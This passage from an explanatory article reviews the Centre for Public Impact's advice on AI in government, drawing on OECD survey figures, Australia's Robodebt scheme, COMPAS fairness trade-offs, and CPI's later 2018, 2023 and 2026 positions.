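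Projects with a specific task can produce clear results. In Peru, courts use a system to draft protection orders for victims of domestic violence, and the OECD reports that it cut drafting time from three hours to 40 seconds. That is a large gain if drafting caused the delay, but how soon victims get protection also depends on how long a judge takes to check and sign the order.

### Build capacity

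The second recommendation concerns the "human and technical building blocks" that AI requires. The benefits office needs several hundred old claims for which staff know what was missing, and someone who can compare the software's answers with the staff's, before it buys the document checker. It also needs a contract that lets it inspect mistakes. If the software accepts the wrong document, a caseworker has to chase the right one, which cancels the time saved. A person entitled to help may give up if the software rejects a valid document.

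A lack of skills remains the most common obstacle in the OECD's work. In Britain, 70% of government bodies called it a barrier to adopting AI. In a union survey of 2,000 Australian public servants in late 2024, 92% said they had received no training in using AI, although the government has since made a course available to all public servants. In the OECD's 2026 report, 32 of 36 countries had some training, but only 13 taught staff how to use AI in public services.

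An office that uses general-purpose models needs fewer specialists to build tools and more staff who can recognise a false summary. The OECD found that many governments are still working out which skills they need and who should have them.

Data is also still a bottleneck, mainly because agencies struggle to share it. A benefits office that wanted to confirm claimants' earnings without asking for payslips would need the tax authority's records, and a better AI model would not give it the legal right to them. Only 59% of OECD countries have a data strategy for the public sector.

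Régis and colleagues warn that companies selling to a public body may refuse to let it inspect the software that determines who gets welfare, a further problem that CPI's summary does not mention. They propose that governments negotiate together, as some did for vaccines, for the right to audit what they buy. Only 21 of the 36 countries in the OECD's survey offer their agencies central support for buying AI.

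### Adapt structures

The third recommendation is that governments adapt their "cultural, regulatory and legislative environments". In the benefits office, someone would have to decide whether the software may reject a claim or only flag it, who may switch it off, and how a claimant can get a person to review the claim. Caseworkers also need to be able to overrule the software without damaging their careers. The OECD notes that some governments make officials justify in writing any decision to depart from a system's advice, which encourages them to follow the advice.

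To "adapt" the law could mean removing rules that obstruct AI or adding rules that restrain it, and governments have done both. Under American policy from April 2025, federal agencies must remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements". Canada requires federal departments to assess the risks of an automated decision system before they use it, and to publish the result. French law entitles people to an explanation of decisions an algorithm has made about them. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein lets people object to an automated decision and have a human reconsider it. The European Union's AI Act bans governments from scoring citizens on their social behaviour, but most of its provisions did not yet apply in early 2026.

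All 36 countries in the OECD's survey have at least some principles or rules for AI in government. Far fewer have the checks that would catch a faulty system:

| Use or check | Countries out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Use AI in internal processes | 31 |
| Use AI in public services | 27 |
| Require a risk assessment before use | 14 |
| Have internal committees that review AI | 12 |
| Audit systems after they go into use | 11 |
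| Keep a public register of algorithms | 6 |

The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* separates the two meanings of "adapt" by advising governments to strengthen what makes adoption possible, such as data and skills, and to establish safeguards. It also recommends engaging the public, which has no separate heading among CPI's three recommendations. Engagement could help the invented benefits office at the first step, since claimants know which part of the form confuses them. But only 15 of the 36 countries involve a service's users when they introduce AI, and eight have a way for citizens to give feedback or complain.

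### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a hard test of the three recommendations. Between 2015 and 2019, it used automation to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *How might artificial intelligence affect the trustworthiness of public service delivery?* notes that the scheme was "not an example of AI"; its software applied a simple, incorrect rule.

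The scheme used income averaging. It took a person's annual income from tax office records, spread it evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. But welfare entitlement depended on earnings in each fortnight. In an invented example, someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims $500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights. Averaging puts their income at $1,000 in every fortnight. If nobody with that income qualifies for the benefit, the system demands 13 × $500 = $6,500 that the person does not owe.

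The New Daily (2023) reported that the Australian government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people under the Robodebt scheme. The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme called averaging income without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" (preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). According to APRA's overview, *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Commission also found that the scheme broke the income rules in the Social Security Act.

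Defining needs would probably not have stopped Robodebt. The government had a clear aim, to recover overpayments and save money, and the scheme seemed to serve it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later wrote of the "unreality" of the projected savings. A needs assessment would have helped only if it had made accurate debts the goal and required staff to check a sample against payslips before any letters went out.

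More capacity would not have been enough either. Under the same managers, better technical staff might only have helped the department send out the wrong debts faster. The calculation did not require a data scientist, and people inside and outside the government saw the fault. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says that ministers dismissed warnings from public servants, victims and legal experts for almost five years. That statement comes from a government describing its political rivals, but The New Daily also reported evidence to the inquiry that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality.

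Adapting structures comes closest, depending on how the government adapts them. The law already prohibited what the scheme did. A government that saw the law as an obstacle could have changed it to permit averaging, which would have made the debts lawful but no more accurate. Australia lacked a way to make officials stop when they were acting unlawfully. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. It ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in 2019.

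Tito's advice to start where the risks are limited should have ruled out Robodebt, since a false debt can be disastrous for someone on a low income. But the officials who ignored legal warnings would also have judged the risk. An assessment independent of the project would be safer, provided it covered all automated decisions, as Canada's does, and not just those made with AI.

One of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations was for a body to monitor automated decisions across government, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. Such a body would need the power to halt a scheme, because Robodebt kept sending out debts while several oversight agencies held inquiries into it.

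## Reception and CPI's change of position

Outside CPI, "Destination Unknown" seems to have attracted little documented attention. The main press coverage was the interview in GovInsider, which ran under CPI's own byline. The OECD's *Hello, World* (2019), a long guide to AI in the public sector, lists nothing by CPI or Tito in its references. It does list similar work by consultancies, such as a 2017 Deloitte study of the time and money that AI could save governments, and a report co-written by Nicolas Miailhe, a contributor to CPI's series.

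No academic review or submission to the British Parliament is known to cite the paper either. This is only weak evidence that it was ignored, because CPI wrote it for officials, who seldom publish lists of what they have read.

### Value judgements in code

By mid-2018, CPI was writing less about what AI could do and more about who decides how it should do it. Danny Buerkli, then CPI's programme director, called governing "fundamentally a normative exercise" in the Bennett School's *Developing AI for Government* (2018), in which a panel discussed the role of private companies in government AI. His reason was that much of what governments do has no objectively right answer. Officials have always made value judgements, but using an algorithm means someone has to turn them into code.

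Buerkli's example was COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend and informs judges' decisions. He said that the company had built in a particular idea of fairness, which made the true positive rate (the share of reoffenders whom the tool had flagged as high-risk) equal for black and white defendants. The false positive rate (the share of non-reoffenders whom it had flagged as high-risk) was twice as high for black defendants.

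Buerkli probably named the wrong measure. Defenders of COMPAS usually argue that its scores have a similar predictive value for both groups, meaning that about the same share of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend. The table shows the difference with invented figures for two groups of 1,000 defendants. The false positive rate is twice as high in group A in both versions.

| | Group A | Group B, equal true positive rate | Group B, equal predictive value |
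|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 360 | 288 | 216 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 240 | 144 | 144 |
| True positive rate | 72% | 72% | 54% |
| False positive rate | 48% | 24% | 24% |
| Predictive value | 60% | 67% | 60% |

In the version Buerkli described, the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in each group, but its flags are less reliable for group A. In the other version, its flags are equally reliable for both groups, but it misses 46% of reoffenders in group B and only 28% in group A. It also wrongly flags a larger share of the people in group A who don't reoffend, so both kinds of mistake lead to harsher treatment of that group.

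A designer cannot remove the conflict by making every measure equal. If p is the share of a group who reoffend and v is the predictive value, the definitions give:

false positive rate = true positive rate × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

The term p/(1 − p) is 1 for group A and 0.67 for group B. If both groups had the same true positive rate and the same predictive value, group A's false positive rate would have to be 1.5 times group B's. No useful tool that sometimes flags the wrong people can equalise all three measures while the groups reoffend at different rates. If a court counts a new arrest as reoffending, part of the gap in reoffending rates may also come from where the police patrol.

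Buerkli's main point still holds despite his probable mistake. Someone has to choose which measure to equalise, and he accepted that such choices are inevitable, since teachers and social workers make similar ones all the time. He complained that the judges and parole officers who relied on COMPAS hardly knew which idea of fairness it used, and that its data scientists had not realised they were choosing one. He based this on CPI's conversations with both groups but gave no details. His own apparent confusion suggests that even an informed reader can easily mistake one measure for another.

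Buerkli expected companies to build most government AI because experts were scarce. He wanted citizens to be able to examine, appeal and change an algorithm's decisions in the same ways as an official's. Others on the panel disagreed about how much work to outsource. Gilles Babinet, France's digital champion to the European Commission, thought governments should "enthusiastically subcontract" and regulate the contractors strictly. Antonio Weiss, a director at a British consultancy, wanted departments to bring in AI researchers and train senior policymakers. Either way, a government that buys a risk score would have to specify in the contract which errors matter most, and would need staff who could check the error counts.

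### The 2018 report

CPI published its second report on the subject, *How to make AI work in government and for people*, in October 2018 and launched it at the Tallinn Digital Summit, a meeting of governments in Estonia. CPI's central claim was now that AI must have legitimacy before it can be of value to governments and citizens, which made public support a condition of successful adoption. In 2017, according to the summary page, CPI had warned that governments would lose legitimacy by adopting AI too slowly.

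Buerkli explained the reasoning in the Centre for Public Impact's *It's time to demystify the use of AI in government*. He wrote that if people do not trust what a government does with AI, a backlash will follow and the public will lose the benefits. He cited polling in which citizens were generally positive about government AI, although 51% opposed using it to decide guilt or innocence in a criminal trial.

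The two claims are compatible but lead to different first steps. A government worried about lagging will look for systems to introduce, while one worried about a backlash will seek consent. Neither claim helps a government judge whether a system works. People may trust an inaccurate risk score or distrust an accurate one, so a government still needs to measure errors separately from opinion.

Flood (2018), in *If citizens don’t see your AI as legitimate*, lists the report's five-point plan. Most of it has a forerunner in the 2017 advice:

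| Advice in 2018 | Nearest advice in 2017 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the real needs of end-users | Identify departmental need (summary) | Starts from users instead of the department |
| Focus on specific, doable tasks | Start where risks to citizens are limited (Tito's article) | Asks whether a task is feasible, not whether it is safe |
| Build AI literacy in the organisation and the public | Build human and technical capacity (summary) | Adds the public |
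| Keep maintaining and improving systems | None in the summary | New |
| Design for extended scrutiny | Adapt culture, regulation and law (summary) | Adds openness to outsiders; legal reform loses its heading |

Starting from users instead of departments is an improvement. If the officials behind Robodebt had started from welfare recipients, they would have had to ask whether the debts looked right to those recipients. The advice on maintenance also fills a gap. If a new surgical routine shortened stays for broken hips, a hospital's formula would keep predicting the longer stays until someone refitted it to newer records.

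The second point is a step backwards if it replaces Tito's advice. Scoring suspects in a police station is a specific and quite doable task, but a mistake can do serious harm.

CPI's contributors had already called for parts of its new position. In CPI's *12 Top Tips*, Aaron Snow urged transparency, and Michael Barber wanted an ethical framework for government AI because otherwise "it could run away from us". CPI also still favoured taking risks. Tito had written that "no progress is possible without an element of risk", and in the 2018 report CPI warned governments against focusing on risk management "at the expense of experimentation" when they buy technology. Yet Margot Gagliani of CPI, who presented the findings, told governments to be "very circumspect" about where AI was heading. Governments could both experiment and be circumspect by running a small pilot that officials can easily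 stop, but not by using a system that makes final decisions about people's liberty.

### Four case studies

CPI acknowledged in 2018 that examples of governments already using AI were hard to find. It researched four:

- Durham Constabulary, an English police force, was testing the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which helps custody officers decide what to do with people they have in custody.
- Allegheny County, in the United States, gave social workers a risk score to help them decide which calls to a child-protection hotline to investigate.
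- Several countries in the OECD were testing AI in the collection and processing of taxes.
- Britain, Singapore and others were starting to use software that reads text, for example to sort freedom-of-information requests or analyse feedback from citizens.

Only the last of these is clearly low-risk. In Durham and Allegheny County, a wrong score could affect whether someone faces prosecution or whether a child stays in danger. The Allegheny score also involves a value judgement of the kind Buerkli described. With a low threshold for investigation, social workers catch more abuse but visit more innocent families, and no calculation can settle how many of those visits are justified to avoid missing one case.

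Buerkli considered Durham a comparatively good example. The force began developing the tool in 2012, published details of the model and introduced it as an experiment, with researchers from Cambridge University reviewing its effectiveness. He conceded that "many open questions" remained about how well it performed. The openness is an advantage over COMPAS as he described it, because outsiders can see some of the choices in the model, but it does not show that officers made better decisions with the tool than without it. The Cambridge researchers were also partners in the project they were reviewing.

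The tax case is harder to use. CPI left the countries anonymous because the subject was sensitive. Tax authorities may have good reason to hide how they select people for audit, since evaders could adapt. But outsiders cannot check a success in a country that CPI does not name, and CPI told governments in the same report to be open to scrutiny.

The report got some coverage in the trade press. Flood wrote about it for a site on digital government, and ITS International's *AI ‘won’t live up to the hype’, warns thinktank* (2018) summarised it for readers in the transport industry. Both articles mentioned CPI's link to BCG, its parent firm, but neither quoted an outside critic. ITS International also cited some evidence from BCG for the problem CPI proposed to solve. In a BCG survey of 14,000 internet users in 30 countries, 32% were strongly concerned that the moral and ethical issues of AI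 remained unresolved.

### The 2023 notice

In a June 2023 notice on the paper's web page, the Centre for Public Impact (CPI) distanced itself from some of the "information, analysis, and recommendations" in "Destination Unknown". CPI explained that AI and the debate on its ethics had advanced rapidly, and that its own purpose and approach had "significantly evolved".

The notice falls well short of a retraction, because CPI did not say which parts of the report it had abandoned. Readers cannot tell whether CPI still believes that slow adoption threatens legitimacy, or whether it still supports all three recommendations. The notice also contains no factual corrections. ChatGPT, released about seven months earlier, may have prompted the review, but CPI did not mention it.

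CPI promised a "refreshed vision for the responsible use of AI" to replace the old position, but it does not appear to have published a document described as that vision. It continued to work on AI projects. According to its *Google announces grantees for AI for the Global Goals Impact Challenge* (2023), CPI spent that year helping Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, identify promising proposals. Fifteen organisations received a total of $25 million.

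### CPI's views in 2026

A group of articles from 2026 comes closest to a new position. In the Centre for Public Impact's *Relational infrastructure* (2026), Anika Baset and Gabrielle Beran argue that AI will serve governments well only if people have ways to deliberate, share what they know and act together. They call the institutions and habits that make this possible "relational infrastructure". One example is vTaiwan, a Taiwanese initiative in which citizens discuss policy and make recommendations. Another is Google.org's AI Collaboratives, which bring researchers, officials and frontline workers together around tools such as software that detects wildfires.

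They argue that AI can process more data but cannot decide which trade-offs a community will accept. A government can learn from its mistakes and may strengthen its legitimacy by involving residents in running a system, but it will weaken its legitimacy if it introduces a system nobody can question. This keeps the 2018 emphasis and goes further, since residents would help govern the system after its launch as well as inspect it.

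Baset and Beran also reverse two of the Centre for Public Impact's early views, that governments would infer citizens' preferences from data and that computing weakened the case for devolution. They want AI to support devolution by giving governments enough information about results to let local bodies make more decisions. AI could support either centralised or devolved government, so the change reflects CPI's values more than any discovery about the technology.

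There is little evidence for the new position. Baset and Beran rely on analogies, such as the spread of literacy and public debate after the invention of printing, and they admit that relational work is hard to measure or to justify in a business case. They also cite Robodebt as a case of technology introduced without respect or community trust. That describes part of the failure, but the government also ignored warnings it received, so more consultation alone would not have been enough.

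A second set of articles concerns Australia. In the Centre for Public Impact's *Universal Basic Intelligence (UBIQ)* (2026), the first of four parts, Jason Tabarias and Suhit Anantula propose treating AI as a public service comparable to state schools. They want every Australian to be able to use, question and shape AI for their own purposes, with help from places such as libraries and neighbourhood houses. They do not mean free subscriptions to AI models. The proposal would require stable public funding and AI trained with respect for local and Indigenous knowledge.

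The second part, the Centre for Public Impact's *Beyond the Frontier*, explains why access to AI is not enough. Office workers can learn to use AI during paid hours and then apply it at home to a disputed bill or a benefits claim, while care workers and tradespeople don't get that practice. The article warns that a person's capability will become their potential multiplied by the quality of their AI, so advantages will compound.

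Whether AI widens gaps in ability depends on how it helps people. Suppose two people start with abilities of 1 and 1.2. If AI doubles the first and triples the second, the gap grows from 20% to 80%. If it doubles both, the gap stays at 20%, and if it adds 1 to each, the gap shrinks to 10%. The article assumes something like the first case without offering evidence, and the first part of the series concedes that some AI is already largely free and rapidly improving. The point about practice at work is more persuasive, because a care worker still needs time to learn free software.

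*Beyond the Frontier* asks governments to make four changes:

- fund local organisations that people already trust;
- judge AI policy by its effect on the most disadvantaged instead of on office productivity;
- let communities control their own knowledge through public data trusts;
- replace short competitive grants with long-term support.

These priorities are clearer than the 2017 report's general advice to build capacity, but the article gives neither a cost nor a way to measure the "agency" it proposes to spread. For instance, a city library could count how many people it had helped to challenge a bill and compare the results with those of a library without the programme.

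CPI's outside interests have also changed since 2017, when the obvious one was BCG. CPI now also works with companies that sell AI. It was preparing a report with Amazon Web Services on what Australians will expect of government, and it says it stewards a $30 million initiative to help organisations that work with governments use AI. That description matches a programme in *Meet the Google.org Impact Challenge*. fundsforNGOs lists CPI among the outside reviewers of applications for the programme's grants of $1 million to $3 million. *Beyond the Frontier* rejects the idea of a "tech-funded training scheme", but its main example of good practice is an AI training fund that Google.org pays for and CPI runs.
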